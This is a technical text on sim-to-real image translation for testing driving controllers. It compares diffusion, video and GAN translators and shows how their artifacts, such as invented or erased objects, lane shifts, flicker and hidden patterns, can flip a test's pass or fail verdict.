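Here $z_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $t$ runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network receives $z_t$, $t$ and usually a text description $c$. It learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (\epsilon - z_0) - v_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2.$$

Subtracting $t$ times a perfect prediction from $z_t$ would give the clean image at once. But at high noise levels, many different images could have produced the same $z_t$, and the squared error trains the network to predict their average, which is blurry. The model therefore moves only a short way in the predicted direction, predicts again from the slightly cleaner image, and gradually arrives at one image. Older diffusion models use square-root weights, $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$,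 and predict the noise itself, but they also denoise in small steps for the same reason.

Most current diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder turns the frame into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model works on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. In the models that NVIDIA describes in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), each cell of the grid covers 16 by 16 pixels and up to four video frames. Compression can therefore lose fine detail, such as a lane line two pixels wide, before the diffusion model processes the image.

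### Starting from a half-noised frame

A diffusion model given only the text "a road in autumn" will generate a road, but not the one in the simulator. SDEdit is a simple remedy in which engineers start from the simulator frame, add noise to it up to a level $t_0$, and let the model remove the noise. The model replaces whatever the noise has hidden with something typical of its training images, and whatever is still recognisable stays roughly as it was.

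The equation can be used to estimate which shapes stay recognisable. For example, a lane line of 200 pixels might be 0.7 brighter than the asphalt, on a scale from 0 to 1. At $t_0 = 0.5$ the difference shrinks to 0.35 and each pixel carries noise of 0.5. Averaged over the 200 pixels, the difference is still about ten times the remaining noise. At $t_0 = 0.9$ it is only 1.1 times the noise, so the line is barely detectable. For a road surface of 10,000 pixels with an original contrast of 0.3, the difference at that level is still 3.3 times the noise. The numbers would differ on a compressed grid, but large shapes should still survive more noise than small ones.

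With $t_0$ near 0, the output still looks like the rendering, while values near 1 produce a realistic road that may barely resemble the source. For lane keeping, there may be no intermediate value that works well, because asphalt texture and lane lines are both small features, and noise strong enough to let the model redraw the texture also weakens the lines. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) chose a noise level of 50 percent for a step of this kind in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, because higher levels risked losing essential features of the road.

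### Instructions, masks and edge maps

InstructPix2Pix gives the network the source frame at every step, together with an instruction such as "change season to autumn". It makes three predictions and combines them:

$$\tilde v = v(\varnothing, \varnothing) + s_I\,[v(I, \varnothing) - v(\varnothing, \varnothing)] + s_T\,[v(I, c) - v(I, \varnothing)].$$

$I$ is the source frame, $c$ is the instruction and $\varnothing$ marks a missing input. Each bracket is the change in the prediction from adding one input, and the image guidance $s_I$ and text guidance $s_T$ scale these changes. When both are 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction from both inputs. Baresi and colleagues used $s_I = 2$ and $s_T = 10$. They found that too much image guidance made the edit barely visible, while too much text guidance damaged the road. The damage makes sense because the instruction "change season to autumn"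 doesn't specify where the road bends.

Inpainting keeps part of the frame unchanged. Engineers supply a mask of that part, and the model generates new content only outside it. A common method is to overwrite the protected region at every step with the original, noised to the current level, so that the new surroundings develop around it. Baresi and colleagues protected the road using the simulator's exact mask, so the road stayed the same in the output.

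The size of the mask determines how much of the simulated image is kept. If the mask covers the whole frame, nothing changes, and if it covers nothing, the model generates a new image from the text. A road mask leaves the asphalt looking rendered, so a controller that fails because of the rendered asphalt will probably still fail. The mask protects only the road surface, so the model could paint over an obstacle standing on the road unless the engineers add it to the mask.

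The seam between a rendered road and a generated landscape can look odd. To soften it, Baresi and colleagues added half-strength noise to the whole inpainted image and denoised it again, guided by an edge map of the original frame. Human raters found the results somewhat more realistic than plain inpainting, but the road was no longer an exact copy of the rendered one.

ControlNet adds a second network to a trained diffusion model to process a control image, here the edge map, and leaves the original model unchanged. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's version, in which the second network starts as a copy of some of the original model's blocks. Its output passes through layers whose weights start at zero, so the control image has no effect when training begins. The second network gradually learns to use the control image, while the original model keeps its ability to generate realistic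 images because its weights are frozen.

Engineers set a weight for the edge guidance. At zero, the source frame has no effect on the output. At a high weight, the output reproduces every edge in the frame, including the outlines of rendered shadows. Baresi and colleagues found that stronger guidance preserved the road better, while weaker guidance gave more varied and realistic images.

The choice of control matters as much as its weight. A painted line is flat, so it does not appear in a depth map. In one *Cosmos-Transfer1* example, the model omitted the solid line in the middle of the road when it received only depth, but included it when NVIDIA added a segmentation map. The car in that scene had to cross the line to get round some traffic cones, so omitting the line changed the traffic situation.

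### From single frames to video

A diffusion model that translates frames one at a time usually draws new noise for each. Details that the source frame doesn't determine, such as the grain of the asphalt or the shape of a tree, may therefore change from frame to frame, making the video flicker. Baresi and colleagues warn that consecutive frames can differ drastically. Reusing the same noise helps only partly, because the noise pattern stays fixed to the screen while the road moves past.

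Flicker could make a controller jerk the wheel when nothing on the road has changed. It is a particular problem for controllers with a memory, such as Chauffeur, which would receive 100 mutually inconsistent frames.

Video diffusion models denoise a block of frames together, and each frame can draw on information from the others, which keeps colours and textures stable. The models also receive a control image for every frame, such as a depth map, which ties the geometry to the simulator. If the simulated car moves half a metre, the depth maps change accordingly. In failure testing, consistency between frames can be a problem because it can also make invented details persist. An invented lane line that appears in a single frame will hardly move the car, but one that lasts three seconds could steer it off the road.

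Many video models also need the controls for a whole clip before they start. That works for replaying a recorded failure, but in a rerun the later frames don't exist until the controller has acted on the earlier ones. *Cosmos-Transfer1* generates five seconds of video at once, which took 141.7 seconds on one GPU and 4.2 seconds on 64. Even with 64 GPUs, the controller could not influence anything within those five seconds.

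### Cosmos-Transfer

The general version of Cosmos-Transfer1 accepts four controls: a blurred copy of the source video, edges, depth and segmentation. NVIDIA trained a separate branch for each, using 1,024 GPUs for two to four weeks per branch. Engineers can give the branches different weights in different parts of the image. For example, they can use edges and the blurred copy to keep the foreground close to the source, and let the background vary more. When NVIDIA raised the weight of the blurred copy on foreground objects from 0 to 0.5, the structural similarity of those objects to the source rose from 0.43 to 0.81.

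For driving, NVIDIA trained another version on 360 hours of recordings, with LiDAR scans and detailed maps of lane lines, road boundaries, signs and moving objects. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses. In one scene, the model reproduced the traffic cones from LiDAR alone but drew the lane markings incorrectly. The overlap between generated and actual lanes was 48.2 percent with LiDAR, 50.4 percent with the map and 51.6 percent with both, so adding an exact map made surprisingly little difference. The figures include the mistakes of the network that located the lanes in the generated video, so they don't mean that half the lanes were wrong.

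NVIDIA described the next version, Cosmos-Transfer2.5, in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025). It has 2 billion parameters, while the first version has 7 billion. Its training data included depth maps for 10 million videos, segmentation for 3 million, and edges and blurred copies for 14 million. With all four controls at equal weight, edge agreement on a 0-to-1 scale rose from 0.26 in the first version to 0.41, and segmentation agreement from 0.74 to 0.76.

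Both versions generate long videos in pieces of 93 frames, each continuing from the last, so errors build up. On 17 videos of 30 to 120 seconds, visual quality fell much less over time with the newer model. NVIDIA measured this with a score for how good the video looks, which would probably not drop if a lane slowly drifted sideways.

The driving models from November 2026 follow a simplified drawing of the scene with lane lines, road boundaries, signs, traffic lights and boxes for road users. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* reports results for an offline model that generates whole clips and a faster one that streams its output. The offline model reduced a measure of geometric disagreement between consecutive frames from 0.530, for Cosmos-Transfer2.5, to 0.473. NVIDIA also counted missing and invented objects and combined them into a score from 0 to 1:

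| Road users | Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | Offline model | Streaming model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.741 | 0.908 | 0.853 |
| Pedestrians | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.389 |
| Cyclists | 0.151 | 0.537 | 0.428 |

The translators are probably better than their scores in this test, because the control drawings came from imperfect perception data and the automatic counting also makes mistakes. Even so, the pedestrian scores are far too low to assume that a pedestrian in the simulator will still appear in the translated image.

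The text prompt can also override the controls. In one example with a related model for robots, the depth map showed an object in the robot's raised hand above an empty table, but the prompt described the object as lying on the counter, and the model drew it there. Anyone writing a prompt for a driving test should therefore be careful about naming objects and should not say where they are.

### NeuralSRender

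NeuralSRender uses more data from the renderer. For every frame it receives five of the renderer's G-buffers: depth, surface direction, base colour, and how metallic and rough each surface is. Unlike depth, base colour shows lane markings. A small network merges the buffers with the noisy video, and a pretrained video model with 5 billion parameters removes the noise. A text prompt sets the weather and the time of day.

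Training data is the difficulty, because simulators provide exact buffers but unrealistic images, while real videos have no buffers. Lu and colleagues used another model to estimate buffers for the real videos. Because these estimates contain errors, the researchers trained their model in two stages. They first trained it to use the buffers from 1,795 clips of a simulated city. They then froze the trained parts and added a small set of new weights, which they trained on 5,819 real clips to reproduce the look of real footage.

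When Lu and colleagues left the merging network unfrozen in the second stage, a measure of depth error rose from 0.0324 to 0.0387. When they mixed simulated and real clips in a single stage, the error rose less, to 0.0347, but the model sometimes drew the rear of a car as its front and distorted road markings. With depth as the only input, the error was 0.0602, the highest of any variant. This was apparently because one depth map can't represent both near and distant parts of an outdoor scene well.

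On 1,143 clips from CARLA, NeuralSRender's videos were statistically much closer to real ones than those of Cosmos-Transfer2.5, with a distance of 600 against 982. Its depth error was only slightly lower, at 0.0324 against 0.0335, and two relighting methods that change the scene less had lower depth errors than either. Lu and colleagues gave Cosmos-Transfer2.5 only edge maps, so the comparison doesn't show how well it performs with all its controls. Depth error also misses some mistakes that matter for lane keeping, such as a lane line painted half a metre too far to the left, which leaves the depth of the road unchanged.

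### What a controller does with the translated images

Lu and colleagues evaluated NeuralSRender by image quality and by training perception models on its output, not by a controller's failures. A vehicle detector trained on translated CARLA videos scored 40.6 on real images, against 35.1 for one trained on the raw renderings. A segmentation network's score rose from 32.4 to 40.8. Translation with depth alone lowered the detector's score to 30.9, so a poor translation can make training data less useful than the raw renderings. The gains are little evidence that particular frames are translated accurately, which a failure test depends on, because good training data only has to be right on average.

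NVIDIA's driving evaluations also measured the generated video and LiDAR data, but did not use them to run a driving controller. NVIDIA did measure a robot's performance in a test of Cosmos-Transfer2.5, though this again tested the output as training data. A robot trained on altered versions of 100 real demonstrations completed 24 of 30 trials in mostly unfamiliar conditions, compared with 5 of 30 with ordinary image augmentation.

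One experiment in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* comes much closer to failure testing, although it involves a humanoid robot putting an apple on a plate. A simulator ran the physics, and NVIDIA changed only the images that the controller received, using either the ordinary renderer or a streaming Cosmos model that redrew the scene from depth. The controller had learned the task from 402 real demonstrations. From 32 starting positions, it succeeded 22 times with the renderer and 27 times with the translated images.

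The translator may have removed false alarms in this test, but its effect was inconsistent across versions of the controller. NVIDIA repeated the test with five other versions, saved at different points in training. Translation raised the success rate for two of them, lowered it for two and made no difference for one. NVIDIA had also tuned the text prompt on the same 32 starts, using the version that did best.

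The matched runs are more informative than the totals. Over all six versions there were 192 pairs of runs:

| Ordinary rendering | Translated images | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 86 |
| Success | Failure | 28 |
| Failure | Success | 31 |
| Failure | Failure | 47 |

The number of successful runs hardly changed, from 114 to 117 of 192, but 31 of the 78 original failures disappeared and 28 new ones appeared. Some of these changes may be due to chance, and since no physical robot repeated these runs, nobody can say which failures were false alarms.

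### Sim2Real Diffusion

*Sim2Real Diffusion* (Samak, Samak and colleagues, 2025) also tested diffusion translation on real vehicles, using controllers trained only in a simulator. Despite the title, the driving tests translated real camera images into simulated ones before passing them to the controller. This worked better than sim-to-real translation in the researchers' comparison. They suggest that removing real-world detail is easier than inventing it, since one simple rendering could correspond to many real scenes.

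One method used a version of Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image model, fine-tuned on 5 to 10 simulator images for each environment. The fine-tuning linked each environment to its own code word, which was then used in the text prompt. A single simulator image also guided the style and did not have to match the real frame. Fine-tuning took at most about 22 minutes on the hardware tested. So few examples are enough only because the base model has already learned from a huge collection of images.

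The researchers also tested how the number of denoising steps affects the image, using a different pretrained model, SDXL-Turbo. One step left the image noisy and hardly changed its style. With 30 steps, the model added a basketball, a hoop and players to a scene that contained none of them.

For the driving tests, the researchers deliberately made the gap between simulation and reality large. Nigel, a small indoor car, had learned to drive on a simulated figure-8 track with white lane markings. The real track consisted of black tissues on a green tablecloth, surrounded by cardboard boxes. Hunter, a larger vehicle, had learned to drive on a simulated dirt road and had to drive on real pavements. Without translation, both vehicles often left their path.

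The researchers compared the diffusion translator with CycleGAN and with domain randomisation, which trains the controller on simulator images with randomly varied appearance. They tested each method in ten trials per vehicle. The Hunter results in the table are from straight paths.

| Vehicle | Method | Training images | Training time | Average route completed | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
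| Nigel | Domain randomisation | 108,000 | 4.8 hours | 78% | 8 |
| Nigel | CycleGAN | 3,400 | 7.6 hours | 89% | 9 |
| Nigel | Sim2Real Diffusion | 10 | 0.2 hours | 96% | 9 |
| Hunter | Domain randomisation | 192,000 | 8.6 hours | 72% | 6 |
| Hunter | CycleGAN | 6,000 | 14.1 hours | 82% | 7 |
| Hunter | Sim2Real Diffusion | 10 | 0.2 hours | 90% | 9 |

The method needs much less data and training time. Its advantage in driving is less certain, because nine successes against seven could easily be chance with ten trials each. Cross-track error is somewhat stronger evidence, since it was 31 percent lower than with CycleGAN for Nigel and 55 percent lower for Hunter. The researchers also report that their method narrowed the visual gap by over 40 percent, but this figure comes from comparing Gram matrices, which contain no information about where the road is.

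CycleGAN was faster, at 18.7 iterations per second for Nigel and 14.6 for Hunter, against 7.1 and 5.8 for diffusion. The diffusion figures are denoising steps per second, not frames. If each frame needed five steps, Nigel would get about 1.4 new images per second. Samak and colleagues consider the speed sufficient for slow vehicles and say faster vehicles may need better computers.

On the indoor track, the translator smoothed out creases and reflections and drew lane markings like those in the simulator. This probably helped the car drive, but in a failure test it could hide the cause of a failure.

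### Distillation into a faster network

Even a few frames per second can be too slow for a large test campaign. Distillation avoids this by using the slow model (the teacher) to produce training examples for a faster network (the student), which then runs in the loop. Baresi and colleagues used diffusion models as teachers and trained 27 CycleGAN students, one for each combination of three diffusion methods and nine driving conditions, such as night or desert. Each student trained on 2,000 simulator frames and its teacher's versions of them.

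The student is faster because it redraws a frame in a single pass. It also flickers less because it uses no random noise. The same frame always gives the same output, and similar frames usually give similar ones. The teacher generates the images, so nobody has to collect real photographs of a desert road.

The student copies the teacher's errors if they get into the training set, and it can add its own. With inpainting, a mask prevents the teacher from changing the road. The student receives no mask and redraws the whole frame, so it can alter the road. CycleGAN's usual training objective also does not use the pairing between simulator frames and teacher images, so the network can move a lane line if the reverse translator can move it back. Baresi and colleagues chose the best version of each student with FID, which does not measure whether the road in a particular frame has stayed in place.

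The student models are probably weakest when the car is in an unusual position. Each student is trained on only 2,000 frames and their translations, a much narrower range of images than the pretrained diffusion model learned from. If few of those frames show the car half off the road, the student will have had little training on the views that occur during a failure.

Another kind of distillation keeps the diffusion model but trains it to use fewer steps. NVIDIA's streaming model for robots uses four steps instead of its teacher's 50, and produces about four frames every 0.4 seconds on one GPU. Its agreement with the source's edges fell from 0.47 to 0.34, and its depth error rose from 0.53 to 0.62. Samak and colleagues also found that a reduced-step version of one model added too much invented content for sim-to-real translation.

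A streaming student also builds on its own earlier frames, so small mistakes can grow. NVIDIA reduced this by having the student continue from its own output during the last stage of training, so that it learned to handle those mistakes. CycleGAN avoids this by translating each frame separately. Baresi and colleagues still ran a semantic check on the student's images during the drive, and passed an image to the controller only if the road area still matched the original.

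## How translation changes image content and the controller's behaviour

A translator can change more than the road area. Lambertenghi and Stocco list colour bleeding, blended features, missing and invented objects, wrong textures and pixel patterns among the known faults of GAN translators. Translators that sample new noise for every frame also add flicker. For failure testing, it helps to sort these faults by how they can affect the test result.

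| Artifact | Driving example | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Added object or marking | A side road appears that doesn't exist, and the controller turns into it | A false alarm |
| Erased object | A parked car disappears from the image | A collision that the controller had no chance to avoid |
| Moved edge | The lane lines appear 0.4 m too far to the right | The car drives off-centre, which can hide a failure or cause one |
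| Changed class or texture | A cracked, faded lane line becomes solid and bright | A failure that depended on the faded line disappears |
| Imperceptible pattern | Faint noise on the asphalt changes the steering, although the frame looks fine | Either a hidden failure or a false alarm, and people can't spot the cause |
| Flicker | A lane line is there in one frame and gone in the next | Jerky steering, and probably some false alarms |

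When translation erases a parked car from the image, the car is still in the simulated world. If the controller hit the car in the raw run, it will probably hit it in the translated run too. The failure then seems to have survived translation, although the controller is now hitting a car it can't see. Shadows, patches of glare and old lane markings are purely visual, so nothing can collide with them. If one of these confused the controller in the raw run, erasing it makes the translated run pass.

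Pahk and colleagues describe a case close to the lane-line example in the table. CARLA's lane lines were blurrier than the real ones on their test track, and they report that their translator corrected the road colour and the cracked, incomplete lines. Their lane detector's accuracy rose from 82.9 to 84.9 percent, compared with 89.7 percent on real images. This correction is sensible if the simulator's lines are unrealistically worn, but the same translator will probably also repair a worn line that a tester included on purpose.

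### Why GAN translators add and remove things

Translation changes image content partly because the adversarial loss rewards a translator for making its output as a whole resemble the real collection. Suppose trees appear at the top of 60 percent of real photographs but only 20 percent of simulator frames, and the rest of both show sky. A faithful translator would keep the 20 percent. The best possible discriminator would then give a patch of trees a score of 0.75 and a patch of sky 0.33, so the translator can improve its score by replacing sky with trees. The two collections match only when it has replaced half of the sky patches.

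Translators from Grand Theft Auto V to German street photographs add trees to the sky in this way, an effect that *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* calls semantics flipping. Richter and colleagues found that several translators also painted a star logo at the bottom of the game frames, because the car that recorded the street photographs had one on its bonnet. Nothing in the discriminator's training distinguished this accident of the recording from real features of the street, such as the texture of the asphalt.

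The same arithmetic applies to obstacles. If 5 percent of the simulator frames in the training set show a traffic cone in the lane, but only 0.1 percent of the real ones do, a faithfully translated cone gets a score of about 0.02. To match the real frequency exactly, the translator would have to erase 98 percent of the cones. In practice its other losses limit this, but training still pushes it towards removing cones. Pairing difficult simulator scenarios with ordinary real footage in the training set therefore pushes the translator to remove the difficulties.

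In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) tested this effect under controlled conditions with brain scans. Their translators turned one type of MRI image (Flair) into another (T1). They started with 1,700 image slices, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They trained 11 versions of each of three translators, raising the share of tumour images in the T1 training set from 0 to 100 percent. For CycleGAN, the Flair set stayed at half healthy and half tumour. They then used a separate classifier to check the translated test images for tumours.

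As the share of tumour scans in CycleGAN's T1 training set rose, the classifier found more tumours in the translated scans. When the training set contained no tumours, CycleGAN removed them from the scans of sick patients, and when every scan in the set had a tumour, CycleGAN added tumours to healthy scans. The classifier was only 80 percent accurate, so the individual percentages are rough, but the trend across the 11 versions is clear.

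A conditional GAN trained on matched pairs was steadier, though its pixel error still varied with the share of tumours, and in the example images the tumours grew as that share rose. A translator trained with only the L1 loss changed least. The comparison somewhat favours the paired methods, because pairing gives both collections the same share of tumours. Cohen and colleagues therefore didn't separate the benefit of having the correct output for each image from the benefit of balanced collections.

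The L1 translator's one serious weakness was that it couldn't translate tumours properly after training on images without any. When trained only on tumour images, it could still translate healthy ones, apparently because every tumour image also contains healthy tissue. The same should be largely true of driving images. A translator trained on frames with obstacles can also learn what ordinary road looks like, since those frames show it, but it can't learn what an obstacle looks like from ordinary road alone.

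### Attempts to stop semantics flipping

The simplest remedy is to collect two sets of images with the same content. Pahk and colleagues did this but still had to tune their translator to stop it bending the lane. They suggest that an imbalance between straight and curved stretches in the training data may have contributed. To choose among four settings, they cropped out the background and the bonnet and measured how well the edges of the remaining road matched before and after translation. The best setting scored 0.451 and the worst 0.403, on a scale where 1 means identical.

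*Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation* proposes SRUNIT, which changes the loss instead. During training, SRUNIT slightly disturbs the input's features and penalises the translator if the content of the output changes. In the tree example, the translator has to turn half of the sky patches into trees and leave the rest as sky. The penalty makes this hard because similar patches must all become the same kind of thing, and turning all of them into trees would produce too many trees.

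In a test that turned label maps into street photographs, using subsets the researchers had deliberately chosen to differ in content, SRUNIT raised the share of pixels that a segmentation network classified correctly to 80.7 percent, from 75.1 percent for the contrastive method it builds on. The gain was much smaller for game frames, which are closer to the problem here. SRUNIT scored 67.2 percent on these, compared with 64.6 for the contrastive method and 66.3 for CycleGAN. On a measure that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, CycleGAN scored slightly higher than SRUNIT, at 23.8 against 22.7.

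*Unpaired Image Translation via Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2022) compared a new method with five others, including SRUNIT, on the same game-to-street task. It reports that other methods often still drew trees in the sky, and that only Richter and colleagues' method, which matches patches by content, produced images similar in quality to the new method's.

Adding a check on labels to the training loss does not fully solve the problem either. Cycada, a relative of CycleGAN, uses a segmentation network to penalise changes of class, yet it was among the methods that painted the star logo. Richter and colleagues suggest that this network, trained on unmodified game frames, may have become unreliable once the translator changed the frames. Despite the logos, Cycada's output was closer to the real photographs than that of any other existing method on a standard statistical measure, with a distance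 of 12.3 compared with 41.4 for the original game frames. Flipping can improve a score of this kind because it makes the two collections of images more alike.

### Information hidden in the image

The cycle loss doesn't reliably prevent flipping. The translator can paint trees over the sky and still hide enough information in the translated image for the reverse translator to restore the sky. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) demonstrated that CycleGAN hides information in this way.

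Researchers trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the generated map, but the dots reappeared in exactly the same places when the map was translated back into a photograph. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found fine variations in areas that had looked blank. The photo-to-map translator had encoded the missing details in the map as a pattern too faint for people to notice.

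Chu and colleagues then damaged the map to find out where this information was. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise that varied over two or more pixels did little harm. The hidden signal was therefore mostly in the finest detail of the image, separate from the visible roads and buildings. It was also spread out. When they added a single tree to a photograph, the generated map changed far beyond the tree's location.

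CycleGAN hides details of the photograph in the map it generates because the cycle loss penalises any difference between the original photograph and the one reconstructed from the map. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a realistic map can't determine details such as the colour of every roof unless they are hidden in it. Real camera images usually contain more irregular detail than rendered ones, so the pressure to hide information is probably greatest when CycleGAN translates real frames into simulator style. The pressure also exists in the other direction whenever the translator has replaced something that the reverse translator must restore.

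In a driving test, an obstacle may therefore survive only as faint noise. The translated frame also contains a pattern that no real camera would produce, and the controller might respond to it, though how strongly is unknown. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, the reverse translator became more sensitive to the hidden signal during training because the two networks learned together. They didn't test a controller trained separately from the translator.

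Translated frames may contain details that people can't see but that affect the controller. Engineers can partly test for this by adding noise of about 3 brightness levels to the frames, or compressing them, and running the controller again. If the steering changes much more than it does when they treat real photographs the same way, the controller is probably reacting to such details.

### Do diffusion and video models have the same faults?

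Diffusion models produce many of the same artifacts, although most have no discriminator comparing two collections. They fill gaps with typical content, so mistakes appear where the source frame gives weak or misleading guidance.

Baresi and colleagues saw diffusion models widen the road and add intersections. In one example, the road went straight in the simulator frame but turned left in the edited one. The researchers rejected images that changed the road too much to use, and 52 to 99 percent passed, depending on the method. Inpainting did best because it leaves the road unchanged.

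The video models from 2025 and 2026 receive more guidance, but that guidance can cause errors. The edge maps that Lu and colleagues gave Cosmos-Transfer2.5 included shadow outlines and other irrelevant details, and the model turned some of them into distorted shapes, lens flares or objects that weren't in the scene. When their own model received only the base colour of each surface, it merged a kerb and the road beside it, which can have almost the same colour, into one flat surface. A lane-keeping controller that uses the kerb to find the edge of the road would have missed that edge.

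Some added content is deliberate. *Cosmos-Transfer1* presents new background objects as an advantage because they make simulated robot scenes more varied. This is reasonable for training data, but in a failure test, a new object is another possible reason why the controller behaved differently.

NVIDIA's newer model, described in *Cosmos 3* (2026), has two versions, and on each driving measure at least one of them equalled or beat Cosmos-Transfer2.5. Trained raters gave its videos 2.82 and 2.86 out of 3 for overall quality. A separate rating of road layout gives a video full marks if lanes, crossings and road users are mostly in the right places, and 2 out of 3 if a few lanes are missing. That is fine for comparing models, but a video with full marks could still contain a misplaced lane that makes a controller fail.

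Video models have improved most clearly on flicker. *OpenLongTail* (2026) generates views for several cameras from a front-camera video. In its examples from unfamiliar scenes, including a snowy street with hardly visible road edges, the road and larger objects stayed stable over 41-frame clips, which would last about two seconds at 20 frames per second. These are selected examples, and a stable road can still be in the wrong place, but the clips show none of the drastic changes that occur when a diffusion model edits each frame separately.

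Diffusion models also make faint changes. Jiang, Ancha and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalies-by-Synthesis*, found that their diffusion model slightly altered pixels throughout the image, even in areas it should have left alone. Without a cycle loss, training doesn't reward hiding information in these changes. Baresi and colleagues distil a diffusion model into a fast CycleGAN, which does use a cycle loss, so hidden patterns could return at that step.

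### What happens to unusual scenes

A simulated counterexample often depends on something rare, such as an obstacle on a bend, and a translator trained on ordinary driving may turn it into something ordinary. Jiang and colleagues' experiment comes close to showing this directly, because they designed their system to remove unusual things.

They trained a diffusion model on off-road images of vegetation, ground and sky, without any people, vehicles or buildings. Then they gave it new images that did contain such things, and had it produce an edited version $x'$ of each input $x$ with a probability proportional to

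$$q(x')\, \exp(-\lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert^2).$$

The first factor is high if the edited image resembles the training images, and the second is high if it stays close to the input. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Removing an object raises the overall score when the gain in resemblance to the training images outweighs the loss from changing pixels.

The model removed people, blended a vehicle into the dirt and covered buildings with moss. In underwater images, it turned camouflaged fish into rocks. Nobody had trained it to remove anything. Jiang and colleagues wanted these edits because comparing the original and edited images reveals where the unusual objects are. In a failure test, the same edits would remove the unusual objects that the controller is being tested on.

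The same trade-off applies to other translators in different forms, since they all have to produce an image that is both typical of the target and close to the source. Jiang and colleagues' set-up is extreme because their training images contained no people or vehicles, whereas a large pretrained model is trained on vast numbers of both. As with the CycleGAN students, the danger is probably greatest when the training set is small.

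Rare objects are still a problem in larger datasets. *FrozenDrive* (2026) reports that bicycles appear only about 2.3 percent as often as cars in nuScenes, a widely used set of real driving recordings, and that such imbalances make generated images of rare classes less accurate. To counter this, it gives rare objects more weight in the training loss. Generated images can then preserve rare objects, as in one of its examples, where a construction vehicle keeps its shape, colour and position across several cameras and consecutive frames.

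Weighting by class helps less when every object is common and only the situation is unusual, such as a lorry lying on its side. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested models with prompts for familiar objects with strange attributes. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew complete objects but often left out the strange attribute, such as the smiling face requested on a rose. R2F, a method designed to bring out unusual attributes, expressed them roughly but badly deformed some objects, including bicycles. The paper attributes these failures to what it calls a common knowledge bias from training on conventional images.

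These models worked from text alone, whereas a driving translator that also receives depth and segmentation maps has much more information. The maps would fix the outline of the overturned lorry, but not which surface is the roof and which is the side. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also lists poor performance on underrepresented data as one of the main limits of diffusion models in this field.

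The car's position can also be rare, as in the frame from *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* where the car had nearly left the road. Engineers could reduce the problem by adding real footage of staged obstacles and bad lane positions to the training set. The footage doesn't need to show the exact failure, but Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that having no examples at all is the worst case, even for a translator trained on paired images.

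### How a small artifact changes a verdict

Research on the reality gap rarely traces a verdict to a particular visual difference. In their 2026 review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found only 61 that reported more than one kind of measurement, such as image similarity together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. They add that even combining measurements doesn't establish which differences caused which verdicts. A simple model of lane keeping can at least show how large an artifact needs to be to change a verdict.

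Write $e$ for the car's cross-track error in metres, positive to the left of the centre line, and $\psi$ for its heading error, the angle between the car and the lane. The controller's steering angle, also positive to the left, is

$$\delta = -k_1 e - k_2 \psi + b.$$

The first two terms steer the car back towards the centre and straighten it. The last term, $b$, is a constant error caused by the translator. The car settles when it is parallel to the lane and no longer turning relative to it, which means that $\psi = 0$ and $\delta = 0$. This leaves a steady offset of

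$$e = \frac{b}{k_1}.$$

If $k_1 = 0.05$ radians per metre and $b = -0.02$ radians, or just over one degree to the right, the offset is −0.4 m, so the car drives 0.4 m further to the right than it would without the artifact. Drawing both lane lines 0.4 m too far to the right can produce this bias. In an image 320 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, that shift is about 11 pixels for a point 10 m ahead.

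Suppose the test fails if the car strays more than 0.9 m from the centre line on either side:

| Largest error without the artifact | Bias $b$ | Largest error with the artifact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 m | −0.02 rad | 0.7 m | Fail becomes pass |
| 0.7 m | +0.02 rad | 1.1 m | Pass becomes fail |

The controller is no better in the first row and no worse in the second.

This calculation assumes that the steering responds linearly to both errors and that $k_1$ and $k_2$ stay the same on translated images. It also assumes that the bias is constant, that the angles are small, that the controller separately supplies the steering needed to follow the bend, and that the car has settled into its offset before the critical moment. A real network may respond quite differently near the lane edge, so the numbers indicate only the scale of the effect.

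The assumption about settling explains why flicker and lasting artifacts have such different effects. As an example, a car with 2.7 m between its axles travels at 10 m/s with 20 frames per second, and $k_2 = 0.73$ lets it return to the centre without overshooting. A bias of 0.02 radians in a single frame moves the car by only about 1 cm. If the bias lasts for 10 m, the shift reaches 19 cm, which is not quite enough to prevent failure in the run that peaked at 1.1 m. After 35 m, it reaches 38 cm. Random flicker moves the car even less than its size suggests because errors to the left and right partly cancel.

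A constant bias can also move a failure to another place. Suppose the raw run drifts 1.1 m to the left on one bend and 0.6 m to the right on the next. If translation shifts the car 0.4 m to the right, it passes the first bend at 0.7 m and fails the second at 1.0 m. Both runs count as failures, but translation has removed the failure on the first bend and caused one on the second.

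## Measuring whether a translated frame keeps its meaning

In the lane-keeping example, moving both lane lines by about 11 pixels was enough to turn a fail into a pass. A frame with that error can look perfectly good, so engineers need measurements that catch it. Some common measurements test whether a collection of translated images looks real. Others test whether one translated frame shows the same things as its source, or whether the controller responds to it as it would to a real photograph of the scene. A good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other two.

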